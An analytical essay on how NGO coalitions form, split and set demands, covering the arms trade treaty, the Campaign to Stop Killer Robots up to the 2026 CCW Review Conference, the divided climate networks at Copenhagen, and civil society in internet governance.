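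A coalition with a shorter agenda than IANSA's would have met the same American veto. Even the landmine campaign had failed to get its ban from a consensus forum. IANSA's long agenda probably did more harm afterwards. The landmine campaigners could take their demand to another forum because they knew exactly what they wanted a treaty to do, and in 2001 the small arms network had no demand that specific.

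In 2003, Amnesty and Oxfam created the Control Arms coalition to campaign for an international arms trade treaty. Saferworld and many veterans of the landmine campaign were part of it, but Human Rights Watch was not. The coalition asked for rules on transfers between countries and left domestic gun laws alone. It also borrowed the landmine campaign's use of victims' stories in its "Million Faces" petition, which brought together people who had suffered from gun violence.

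Governments negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, which let Iran, North Korea and Syria block it in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The treaty bars governments from exporting arms that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and requires them to assess the risks of other exports. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

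This was much weaker than the landmine ban but, unlike the 2001 programme, it was binding. The groups that wanted it secured it by forming a second coalition around a narrower demand, without waiting for every member of the first coalition to agree. Because many of the groups went on working together, this resembles the opt-in model more than fragmentation.

### Who decides what a network campaigns on

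Small arms had a campaign, but activists had proposed action on other weapons for years without interesting the large NGOs. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter investigated why by comparing two weapons that governments had banned, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that had no serious movement for a ban at the time. These were autonomous weapons and depleted uranium ammunition, which uses a dense metal to pierce armour.

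Carpenter's main finding was that a few highly connected organisations have an important influence on which issues a network takes up. Earlier scholars had looked mostly at the activists who propose a new rule and the governments that accept it. Carpenter argued that scholars should also study how the central organisations choose their issues. In disarmament, these were the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. When they commit staff and money to an issue, smaller groups have reason to think it serious and winnable. Carpenter described "a bandwagoning effect in coalitions once one or two key players join". When they decline, the network may not take up the issue, even if there is a good case for it.

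The cases show that a lack of victims cannot be the whole reason campaigners neglected autonomous weapons. Landmines had hundreds of thousands of victims, which might be why campaigners took them up, but governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war. Four cases are too few to rule out every other explanation. For example, the health effects of depleted uranium were in dispute, which alone could have deterred a cautious NGO.

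Autonomous weapons soon became a test of the theory. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, had called for international rules since 2007, and in 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with three other academics. They approached the big disarmament organisations, but Human Rights Watch and the ICRC at first turned the issue down as "too science-fiction". In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech, and in November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A global campaign was under way within months. In a later book, Carpenter presents this as the familiar pattern, in which a campaign grows once gatekeeper organisations take up its issue.

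Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the same events differently. In their view, Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, since it also suggested that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties. At Human Rights Watch, a planning memo that mentioned the issue circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". In March 2012, Article 36, a small British organisation, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think it did so because it didn't want to leave others to define the issue. They find the same order of events in the landmine campaign, where the ICRC endorsed the call for a ban only in February 1994.

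The dates show that the large organisations were not always first, though the motive is an inference. But Article 36 was not much of an outsider, since its founders, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, had helped lead the campaign against cluster munitions and knew the influential people in the field. The academics had no such connections and tried for several years without success. So Carpenter seems right that a small circle decides which issues campaigners take up, though the circle is wider than two organisations and includes individuals who move between them.

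The people who take up an issue first usually choose what the coalition demands. Groups that would have preferred something else must then accept that demand, stay out or set up a rival coalition, so the choice directly affects whether the coalition holds together.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took care to settle their demand first. The campaign dates its formation to October 2012, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the founding meeting of seven NGOs in New York to November. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had helped Jody Williams coordinate the landmine campaign, recalled that those at the meeting agreed on the goal, made themselves the steering committee and planned to invite other NGOs "to endorse the campaign". They brought in Sharkey only later. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

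They asked for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a UN definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

A coalition that recruits in this way avoids a shrinking common range, because newcomers join a position that already exists. It can still grow, as Stop Killer Robots has. The coalition had more than 165 organisations in 65 countries in 2020, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit*, and now has more than 250 in over 70, according to its own *Member organisations*.

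A small group kept control of the campaign. In its terms of reference, Stop Killer Robots (2018) wanted to keep the steering committee to a dozen NGOs at most, so that it would not become "unwieldy". Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists eleven: six international NGOs, a regional network and four national organisations. The committee takes decisions by consensus "wherever possible", which leaves room to proceed without it. It also approves every new member, under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021). Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021.

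The drawback was that endorsing the demand required little of members, and some of them did little about it. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sat on the first steering committee. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen searched the website of its disarmament programme in June 2017, they found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". Laura Boillot of Article 36 named explosive weapons and nuclear weapons as her organisation's priorities that year. Both had their own campaigns, with many of the same members, and Boillot said that running three campaigns at once had left all of them short of money and attention. Wareham also said that funding was falling. This is roughly what Bush and Hadden's theory of crowding would predict, except that the competing campaigns were largely made up of the same people.

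### From a ban to a mixture of bans and rules

ICRAC's founders originally asked for regulation of robotic weapons, and the ICRC leaned the same way. Regulation would have involved long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, which suited roboticists, while a ban suited organisations that had already won two. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, saying that Human Rights Watch did "humanitarian disarmament" instead.

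The campaign kept this demand for about eight years. Amnesty's toolkit of August 2020 still described the campaign's purpose as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now calls more generally for "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems". The campaign wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC recommended much the same policy in May 2021.

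One reason for the change is that autonomy is a matter of degree. Navies already use defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles with little human involvement, and few governments would give them up. A government could also support a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons while defining the term to exclude everything it was building.

The academic critics Rosert and Sauer made a broader argument in *How not to stop the killer robots*, which systematically compared autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that the campaign had copied earlier successful campaigns without adapting its strategy to a different kind of problem, and advised it to reconsider the forum, its arguments and the design of the rules it wanted. The campaign did change the rules it asked for, but the main UN talks stayed in the same forum.

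The new position seems more likely to have been an adaptation to governments than a compromise among members, though the evidence is circumstantial. Some members had leaned towards regulation from the beginning, so the change must have been easier for them to accept than a stricter ban. But the steering committee had worked with that difference since 2013 without changing the demand, which suggests that internal pressure was not the main cause. Governments' positions were a stronger reason to change. By November 2018 only 28 countries had called for a ban, 26 of them associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping mostly of developing countries. Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States had all ruled out negotiating new law.

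The campaign gave up its simplest demand, but rules for every autonomous weapon cover more than a ban on a category that governments can define almost out of existence, so it would be unfair to call the result a lowest-common-denominator position. The new position is less clear, though the campaign has tried to keep its public appeals clear. The web page for Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* still invites visitors to sign a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots".

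Stop Killer Robots also decided to extend its work from autonomous weapons to military uses of AI in the application of force more generally, citing harm to civilians in current wars. The wider scope may help to solve a problem Boillot complained about in 2017, that campaigners could not bring forward victims of a weapon nobody had used. But it also brings in systems that only advise a human commander, and the demand for a ban fits these even less well.

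### The 2026 Review Conference

Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose consensus rule had stopped a landmine ban in 1996. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), the campaign complained that "a couple of states can abuse a concept of 'consensus'" to hold back the majority, and named Russia and the United States. The talks were due to reach a decision at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026.

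By then the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This is a looser test than calling for a ban, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 28 that called for a ban in 2018, but support had clearly spread. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

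*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The draft's wording grew weaker as supporters tried to win over the two opponents.

| Stage | What the draft told governments to do |
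|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and any one of them can block that decision.

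Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", noting that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots said delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement".

Thöni's view has some merit, because the drafting keeps Russia and the United States in the negotiations, and a treaty without them would leave out two of the armies that matter most. But neither country has committed to anything, and the supporters acted as if they would accept any text, however weak. Unlike group D in the earlier example on AI testing, none of them held out for a minimum.

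The campaign's more flexible position had probably helped to attract governments, but under a consensus rule 98 supporters have no more power than 28. The larger number would matter in a forum that votes. The supporters could copy the Ottawa process and negotiate among themselves, or go to the General Assembly as the backers of the arms trade treaty did in 2013. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to look elsewhere. By the time the conference closed, no government had issued an invitation like Canada's in 1996.

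## Climate groups before and after the 2009 Copenhagen summit

Governments at the UN climate talks also decide by consensus. Nearly 200 take part under a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and campaigners attend as observers. For about two decades the environmental groups among these observers mostly worked through one coalition, the Climate Action Network (CAN). By the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 they had split into two blocs with different members, demands and tactics.

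### One network inside the talks

Environmental organisations formed the Climate Action Network (CAN) at the end of the 1980s, shortly before governments began to negotiate. CAN describes its story as "bound to the story of the international climate change negotiations" (Climate Action Network, 2021). Its members relied on insider tactics. They warned of a planetary emergency in scientific language, mastered the technical side of the talks and lobbied delegates. The political scientist Jennifer Hadden wrote a book about the split among climate groups, *Networks in Contention*. In its conclusion, she describes their network as small and cohesive for most of its history (Hadden, 2015).

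It was cohesive partly because many other groups had left. Development organisations lost interest after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission cuts for industrial countries, and turned to poverty and world trade. According to a 2011 essay by Barbara Unmüßig for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, the environmental groups' specialists then became absorbed in the details of the negotiations and gained a status close to that of government delegates. They criticised carbon trading on the margins but generally supported it, and they no longer tried to mobilise a wider public. Apart from the big networks, groups from poorer countries were almost absent. Her essay is a critical view from within the NGO world and leaves out what the specialists achieved, but Hadden quotes it on how divided the groups had become.

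The Climate Action Network (CAN) agrees its common positions by consensus. Members remain autonomous, and CAN presents its charter as an aid to reaching decisions more than a rulebook. Consensus lets a small organisation object as effectively as Greenpeace, provided it can take part. In *The Public Spheres of Climate Change Advocacy Networks*, an ethnography of CAN, Holz (2012) discusses consensus alongside the limits that money, language and technology place on who takes part. Holz also analysed CAN's policy on industrial countries' emissions in terms of three competing kinds of argument, based on science, political realism and social justice. CAN's members therefore debated justice among themselves, and critics outside the network also raised it.

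Consensus became harder to reach as the talks attracted more organisations. Unmüßig counts 171 registered observers at the start, 530 by 2000 and more than 1,297 by 2011, though these figures include universities, churches and trade associations. CAN also took in new members, mainly from the global South, and Unmüßig reports that finding compromises became cumbersome.

### The rise of Climate Justice Now!

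In the mid-2000s, climate scientists' warnings brought development organisations such as Oxfam and Christian Aid back to the UN climate talks. Climate Justice Now! (CJN) began informally in 2007, the year of the UN conference in Bali, and became a full rival to the Climate Action Network (CAN) before Copenhagen. Compared with CAN, CJN had more members from development and global justice organisations, many dating from the 1990s. They talked less about the planet as a whole and more about what inaction would do to poor people, poor countries, indigenous groups and women. They also drew on the experience of activists who had tried to shut down the 1999 trade talks in Seattle. *Explaining Variation in Transnational Climate Change Activism* (Hadden, 2014) calls this "spillover", the passing of ideas, activists and tactics from one movement to another.

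Both networks were discussing fairness by 2008, but at separate meetings. In July, Focus on the Global South, an NGO that later worked with CJN, helped organise a climate justice conference in Bangkok for 170 activists from 31 countries. In October, 150 people from 48 countries attended CAN's "Equity Summit", the network's first since 2001, in Mamallapuram, South India.

Nearly all the groups that still had faith in the UN talks wanted an "ambitious, fair, and binding" agreement. The agreement was meant to keep warming well below two degrees Celsius, cut emissions by up to 90 percent by 2050, and send money and technology to poorer countries. This common position was demanding, but its weakness was that members understood "fair" differently, as they do in a conflationary alliance.

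One disagreement was over who should cut emissions. The two-degree target could not be met unless large emerging economies such as China and India also made big cuts. NGOs in rich countries urged Southern governments to accept this. The Third World Network, India's Centre for Science and Environment and some of CAN's own regional groups refused to support binding cuts for the South until the North made drastic ones, preferably 40 percent by 2020. Groups from small island states wanted ambitious cuts from both North and South. Unmüßig observes that NGOs' demands often resembled their own governments' interests. This made compromise among campaigners about as difficult as compromise among states.

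The groups also disagreed about carbon markets. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a rich country could meet part of its Kyoto target by paying for cuts in a poorer one. Another scheme, REDD, would pay countries to keep their forests standing. Many established NGOs wanted to reform these mechanisms, while more radical groups rejected them as "false solutions" that let polluters keep polluting. Rich and poor groups sometimes took the same side. The Nature Conservancy, an American charity with hundreds of millions of dollars, hoped that REDD would pay for forest protection, and some indigenous organisations hoped it would do so in their own forests.

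The disagreement over carbon markets was harder to settle than one over the size of emission cuts. Groups that want different cuts can agree on a figure in between, but a coalition cannot easily ask governments both to improve a carbon market and to abolish it.

### How protest spread through the network

Hadden wanted to explain why so many groups turned to protest at the same time. Hadden's *Methods Appendix* describes two electronic searches of news media covering 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2009. One combined terms for Europe with terms for climate change, and the other combined the climate terms with words for protests, strikes and demonstrations. Hadden sorted the results by hand and kept actions in the European Union that involved a civil society organisation and crossed borders, either by targeting an international institution or by mobilising people in more than one country. The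 data set recorded each organisation's forms of action, attributes and ties to other organisations.

In the chapter *A Network Approach to Collective Action*, Hadden reports that 16 percent of organisations used contentious actions, such as demonstrations, more than half of the time in 2008, and 58 percent did in 2009.

Hadden found that CAN and CJN were the two dominant coalitions, each with a smaller one close to it, according to *The fracturing of the climate network*, Busby's (2015) review of the book. CAN and CJN shared few members and had few other connections. In the chapter *The Emergence of a Divided Civil Society Network*, Hadden argues that the divisions deepened as the number of groups grew.

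In the statistical analysis, organisations with more ties in 2008 to groups that had used contentious action were more likely to use it themselves in 2009. Hadden proposes three reasons: partners pass on information about what works, share the burden of an action, and influence one another's sense of what is appropriate. Busby recognised this influence from student campaigning in North Carolina and England, where campaigners came to see guerrilla theatre or slipping into a bank's shareholder meeting as acceptable after watching a few activists do it.

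Hadden also checked other explanations, including whether groups were copying protests they had seen in the media, and Busby thinks the book largely rules them out. Hadden and Jasny (2017), in *The power of peers*, studied the question again using network autocorrelation models. In their standard form, these models estimate how far an organisation's behaviour follows the average among its partners, after allowing for the organisation's own characteristics. If three of a group's four partners have protested, that average is 0.75. Hadden and Jasny again found that organisations connected to protesting groups were more likely to protest.

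The study measured ties in 2008 and protest in 2009, so the protests cannot have created the ties. But groups may choose partners that favor similar tactics, and a group already inclined to protest would then have had radical partners in 2008 and joined a blockade in 2009 without their influence. Statistical controls reduce this problem but do not remove it. The study also covers only Europe, where the summit took place, and newspapers are more likely to report a march than a meeting with a delegate. This probably affects the percentages more than the finding about ties.

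Busby's main criticism of the data is that "contention" is too broad, covering everything from a demonstration with a permit and a fixed route to property damage and violence. Greenpeace, which made its name with direct action, belonged to CAN, and many other CAN members were comfortable with an occasional march. Some of the increase from 16 to 58 percent may therefore come from moderate groups joining lawful marches. Busby suspected that separating lawful protest from more confrontational protest would not change the findings much.

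If Hadden is right that groups learn tactics mainly from their partners, a split can widen by itself. When two blocs have few members in common, the groups within each bloc grow more alike, and the blocs grow more different from each other. In that case, the differences between lobbyists and protesters at Copenhagen were partly a result of the split as well as a cause of it.

### Why Friends of the Earth did not bridge the blocs

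Friends of the Earth, an international federation of environmental groups, was one of a handful of organisations with ties to both networks. According to Busby's summary, these organisations were either not interested in acting as brokers or not able to.

An organisation that is moving towards one side has less reason to mediate, and the other side has less reason to trust it. Both may have applied to Friends of the Earth, which had substantive differences with CAN and, according to Unmüßig, had left the network by 2011. Mediation was also harder than in the American pure food campaign, where the brokers had a single demand to translate. A broker between CAN and CJN would have had to negotiate a common policy on carbon markets and on China's emissions, with no authority over either network.

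Unmüßig thought no organisation could have arranged such a negotiation, because civil society had no "strategic center" and never would. Large NGOs that had spent heavily on attending the talks increasingly worked on their own because they were competing for media attention, and they had no time left for strategy debates.

### Two campaigns at one summit

Copenhagen drew the largest mobilisation in the history of the climate talks. The movement formed something close to an event coalition for one day, when a broad alliance organised a huge march. For the rest of the summit, the networks mostly held rival actions. CAN's partner, the Global Campaign for Climate Action, organised a family-friendly demonstration, while climate justice activists prepared for confrontation.

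The authorities prepared for it too. The head of Copenhagen's police intelligence service warned publicly that "violent extremists" would take advantage of peaceful protests. In the chapter *Climate Justice Activism*, Hadden quotes an activist whose group was asleep in a warehouse when police arrived at about 2:30 a.m., locked everyone in and raided the supply room. The police took home-made riot shields and other items that they said protesters could use to get over the conference fence. Activists like these spent most of the summit planning protests, making banners and attending an alternative forum, and had little contact with the lobbyists inside.

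The conference organisers responded to the direct action by severely restricting civil society's access for the final days. The number of people attending may have contributed, but Busby follows Hadden in blaming the protests, and says that tighter control continued at later meetings. CAN's lobbyists had the most to lose, because their influence depended on being in the building when governments made their decisions. The restrictions mattered less to the protesters outside, some of whom did not want the talks to succeed.

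That difference became public after the summit ended with no treaty. Common Dreams (2010) reported that activists were dividing into those who had wanted a deal and those who had not. The UK Youth Climate Coalition and the umbrella group tck tck tck were devastated. A spokesman for Rising Tide, a direct action network, said, "We don't want an international agreement." Writers in a booklet circulated among Climate Camp activists complained that "a hardcore of liberals" had hijacked the camp. No government could have satisfied the whole movement at Copenhagen, because a strong treaty with carbon trading would have been a victory for one part and a defeat for another.

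During the next summit, in Cancún in 2010, NGO forums took place 30 to 50 kilometres from the conference centre, and groups held parallel marches in different places.

### The spread of justice language

Hadden coded governments' speeches and found that the climate justice network had persuaded a handful of states, including Bolivia and Venezuela, to adopt its language. Moderate campaigners also took up this language in later negotiations. The Climate Action Network's *CAN Charter* (2021) now commits that network to "advancing climate justice and equity".

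CJN was only partly responsible for this. CAN held its first equity summit in 2001, six years before CJN existed, and its new Southern members pressed for a debate on justice within the network. Bolivia and Venezuela had left-wing governments that were already at odds with the rich countries. Still, a separate network could make the argument in public without first persuading every CAN member, and CAN might not have agreed to a strongly worded justice position because it sought consensus.

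Busby called these gains "pretty slim pickings". Adding a phrase to a speech or a charter takes little effort, and it did not settle the disputes over carbon markets or burden sharing. It may have made later cooperation easier, because each network could now endorse the other's statements without adopting unfamiliar terms.

### Could a united movement have changed the result?

Hadden argues that the fractured movement had less influence on the 2009 negotiations because it could not present a unified position, but allows that division may not always weaken a movement. Busby accepts Hadden's account of the split but doubts that it affected the main outcome.

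At Copenhagen, governments turned away from the Kyoto model, in which they negotiated binding targets and took them home to ratify. They adopted "pledge and review", under which each country states what it is prepared to do and others examine its progress. Both networks had gone to Copenhagen hoping for a new treaty on the Kyoto model. Busby thinks the financial crisis and an inexperienced American administration had made that unrealistic months before the summit. A binding treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, a nearly impossible majority. Pledge and review let the United States take part without that vote and allowed China to accept some commitments.

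Busby therefore argues that a united movement could not have made this change politically impossible, and that it would not have been good if it had. Campaigners have most influence where leaders already sympathise and where the movement's supporters matter in domestic politics. Climate campaigners had such supporters in few places outside Europe.

The first answer is persuasive. No amount of coordination between CAN and CJN would have supplied the missing Senate votes. Later events also support it, since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, on the pledge model, even though the movement had not reunited. Hadden (2016), in *What Role for Non-State Actors in the New Climate Governance?*, contrasts the warm reception that NGOs, cities and businesses got in Paris with the hostility of Copenhagen. Hadden notes that another reviewer, Johannes Urpelainen, shared Busby's scepticism about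 NGOs' influence inside the UN talks. Hadden suggests that researchers also look for that influence in national policy.

A movement with one message and better access might still have won more on questions smaller than the agreement's overall design, such as finance for poor countries or the rules for carbon markets. Busby's argument does not rule this out. The second answer is more open to dispute. Busby had welcomed pledge and review since 2010 because it brought in the United States, yet American participation proved fragile. The talks in Germany in June 2025 were the first without an official US delegation.

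### Two networks in one constituency

The UNFCCC sorts observers into nine constituencies, including business, trade unions, women and youth. Two networks, CAN and the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice (DCJ), represent the largest constituency, environmental organisations. DCJ has taken the place that CJN once held.

CAN is much larger than DCJ. An overview by the UNFCCC secretariat after the 2021 Glasgow conference puts 13.7 percent of the admitted environmental organisations in CAN, 2 percent in DCJ and 84.4 percent in neither. Yet *DCJ Interventions at Presidency Consultations at COP30*, from the 2025 summit in Brazil, describes DCJ as "one half" of the constituency. Its speakers get slots of 30 seconds to one minute. When the secretariat is short of staff, the two networks also hand out tickets for meetings with limited space.

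The arrangement means the networks don't have to agree on every statement, which probably reduces conflict between them but also gives them little reason to merge. DCJ has about one-seventh as many members as CAN, and in a single network it would risk losing its chance to speak and its freedom to disagree.

The division was still in place in June 2026. Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026) records a speech on behalf of the "ENGO-DCJ constituency" at a meeting with the UN's climate chief, demanding that the global North pay its "climate debt". The networks also still differ on some policies. In *DCJ Interventions at COP30 on Just Transition* (2025), DCJ asked governments to delete a reference to "nature-based solutions", such as forest schemes, arguing that the term was vague and had covered violations of indigenous peoples' rights.

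But CAN and DCJ now often speak together. In *Arrangements of Intergovernmental Meetings (AIM)*, Holle (2025) spoke for both in defence of free speech and peaceful assembly at the talks. In November 2025 one speaker represented both on the institutions needed for a just transition, which means protecting workers and communities as economies give up fossil fuels. A photograph from IISD/ENB (2026), a reporting service that follows UN negotiations, shows a DCJ speaker on 13 June 2026 representing environmental groups, unions, women's groups and youth groups together. This looks like the opt-in model, in which partners speak together only where they agree.

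### The 2025 call for majority voting

On 23 June 2025, during the talks in Germany, CAN, DCJ, the youth and women's constituencies and more than 200 organisations demanded an "urgent reform" of the negotiations, their most ambitious joint project so far. Amnesty International's *Reclaiming Climate Justice* (2025) contains the full text. The boldest proposal in the text is to let governments decide by majority when they cannot reach consensus. The signatories reject a "lowest common-denominator basis" for a process with 198 parties, and point out that the UN General Assembly, the biodiversity convention and the Green Climate Fund can already make decisions without consensus.

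Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* describes how oil exporters insisted on the consensus rule for the climate talks in the early 1990s, on the advice of American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests. The lobbyists openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during meetings, prompting one objection after another.

The call's other demands include a policy on conflicts of interest, an end to commercial partnerships, visas within a week for accredited participants, open negotiating rooms, stronger compliance rules and protection for human rights. In Inside Climate News' *‘Systematically Failed’* (2025), Lien Vandamme of the Center for International Environmental Law, which helped coordinate the call, said that most of the demands had come up at some point in the previous 30 years, but that this was the first time they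 had come together "under a united front".

Procedure suited a joint demand because CAN's lobbyists and DCJ's protesters both suffer from closed meetings and fossil fuel companies' influence, and neither had to change its view of carbon markets to sign. The demands are wide in scope, but several are specific enough that a government could clearly grant or refuse them. The summary calls for decisions by majority vote, while the longer text calls on governments only to "embrace the possibility" of them.

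But changing the rules also requires all governments to agree, including those that benefit from the veto. Campaigners against landmines faced the same problem and moved to a forum where no government had a veto. The signatories hint at this option when they support work outside the UNFCCC, including a proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, a climate treaty among willing states would be harder to make work than the landmine ban, because its members would bear the cost of cutting emissions while countries outside it kept warming the same atmosphere.

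## Civil society in internet governance

In the early 2000s, civil society groups working on internet issues gained a more formal role at the UN than climate campaigners, who had observer status. The internet groups then split over whether companies should have the same role as they did.

"Internet governance" covers several different things. The most technical is the management of domain names and the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another, which is coordinated by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California. The term also covers who can get online and at what price, and rights online such as privacy and free expression. In 2005 a UN working group defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules and procedures that governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply "in their respective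 roles". *Mapping Civil Society Organisation Engagement in Multilateral and Multistakeholder Internet Governance Processes* (Mabika and Emenogu, 2025) still uses this definition, which does not specify the roles.

### A formal role at the World Summit

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. *Digital Solidarities, Communication Policy and Multi-stakeholder Global Governance* (Raboy, Landry and Shtern, 2010) describes the access that NGOs, academics and activists had to UN policymaking there as a precedent. These participants organised themselves into caucuses by region and subject.

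In the first phase, the leading alliance was the Communication Rights in the Information Society campaign, whose members worked on different subjects but broadly shared a commitment to social justice. Governments then failed to agree on who should oversee ICANN, which answered to the US Department of Commerce, and that question became the main subject of the second phase. The Internet Governance Caucus replaced the campaign as the centre of civil society activity. Its members worked on the same subject but, according to Raboy and colleagues, had "wildly divergent" ideas of what they wanted.

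Civil society groups did agree on a position on ICANN. In September 2005 the Internet Governance Caucus (2005) opposed creating an intergovernmental body to oversee domain names and addresses, but asked the United States to give up its special role. The Tunis summit left ICANN in place. The United States gave up its role in October 2016 without passing it to other governments.

The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to anyone who registers. Civil society participants could speak at its open microphones on equal terms with government representatives, which was unusual for the UN. But the forum has very little power, since it takes no votes and passes no resolutions. Its planners also avoided subjects that might drive governments away, and they rejected human rights as a main theme for 2009. Some prominent civil society participants had themselves advised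 against proposing such topics.

### How the Caucus reached agreement

The Caucus began informally. Anyone could join its mailing list or attend its meetings, and it chose coordinators and settled joint positions by rough consensus, without written rules. The *Charter of Working Methods Working Group*, which a sister group at the summit drew up, explains that consensus in this sense does not require unanimity. One reluctant member therefore could not limit the group to positions that everyone accepted. But the coordinators had to judge when agreement was wide enough, which gave them considerable power.

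On 23 February 2005, a founder and former coordinator of the Caucus publicly attacked one of its statements. The founder said a clique of "opinion leaders" from rich countries, all heavily involved with ICANN, was setting the agenda and favouring the private sector's views over those of developing countries' governments. The coordinators resented the suggestion that they had overstepped their limits, because none had been set. Other members had worked on the statement in good faith and were frustrated that one person could discredit it so easily. Norway, Cuba and other government delegations pointed out that civil society was demanding more openness from them than it practised itself.

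The Caucus drafted a charter in 2006, but first it had to decide who counted as a member. Its mailing list had more than 400 subscribers, including officials and company staff who only read it, and no more than a few dozen people had ever been active at one time. If every subscriber had counted as a member, the drafters could not have expected even half of them to vote. Restricting the list to members would have lost the Caucus a useful channel to governments and companies. It therefore kept the list open and let subscribers declare themselves members for the vote. By the 2 October deadline, 67 people had voted, 95 percent of them in favour.

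The charter set out how the Caucus would make decisions and elect and recall its officers. This answered part of the 2005 complaint, since members could now hold coordinators to written rules. But 67 self-declared members could hardly claim to speak for civil society around the world.

### Choosing representatives by lottery

Earlier in 2006, the UN was choosing an advisory group to plan the first Internet Governance Forum, and the Caucus wanted to nominate civil society's members. To avoid another accusation that a clique was in charge, it picked its selectors at random. It borrowed the procedure from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards. The Caucus asked for at least 30 volunteers and numbered them, and a formula used the results of the Irish, British and American lotteries of 1 April to pick five. These five considered 28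 nominees and recommended 15.

The UN appointed only five of the Caucus's 15 nominees. Civil society had hoped for about ten seats out of 40 and got seven out of 46. By Raboy and colleagues' rough count, at least nine of the other members had strong ties to ICANN or to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation close to the engineers. The lottery had made the Caucus's selection hard to manipulate, but the UN could ignore the nominees it produced.

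Appointments tend to cause more bitterness than joint statements because a seat cannot be shared. A group that dislikes one sentence of a statement can sign with a reservation or publish its own statement, but if a rival takes the only seat for Asia, the group is left without one. Whoever chooses the appointees also decides, in practice, which organisations count as civil society.

### Should companies have an equal say?

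The Just Net Coalition formed at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2014 and comprised several dozen organisations and individuals. It opposed the usual form of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society decide together on an equal footing. The argument for that arrangement goes roughly as follows:

1. The internet crosses borders and depends on networks and standards that companies and engineers run, so governments cannot govern it well alone.
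2. Decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect have a chance to influence them.
3. Governments have interests of their own, including surveillance and censorship, which can conflict with those of internet users.
4. All these groups should therefore decide together, so that each can check the others.

The Internet Governance Caucus stated the second premise in almost these words and insisted on a "fundamental difference" between multistakeholder processes and those that governments conduct among themselves.

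The Just Net Coalition's *Contribution to the CSTD ten-year review of the implementation of WSIS outcomes*, a submission to a UN commission, argues instead:

1. The internet has become vital social infrastructure, so many of the rules for it are public policy, even when they look technical.
2. Only those who legitimately and directly represent people have the right to make public policy.
3. Companies do not represent people in this way, and they have profits at stake.
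4. If companies have equal decision-making rights and decisions require unanimity, any company can block a rule that threatens its interests.
5. Companies and NGOs should therefore advise, and elected representatives should decide, through institutions tied to the UN.

The submission gives an example of the fourth premise. At talks in 2014 to prepare a ten-year review of the summit, the Association for Proper Internet Governance, a member of the coalition, wanted the text to address how existing tax rules apply to the digital economy. The wording came from a declaration by the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies. One business representative objected, and could therefore keep out a point those leaders had already agreed on. The association lists the item among the compromises it made for consensus.

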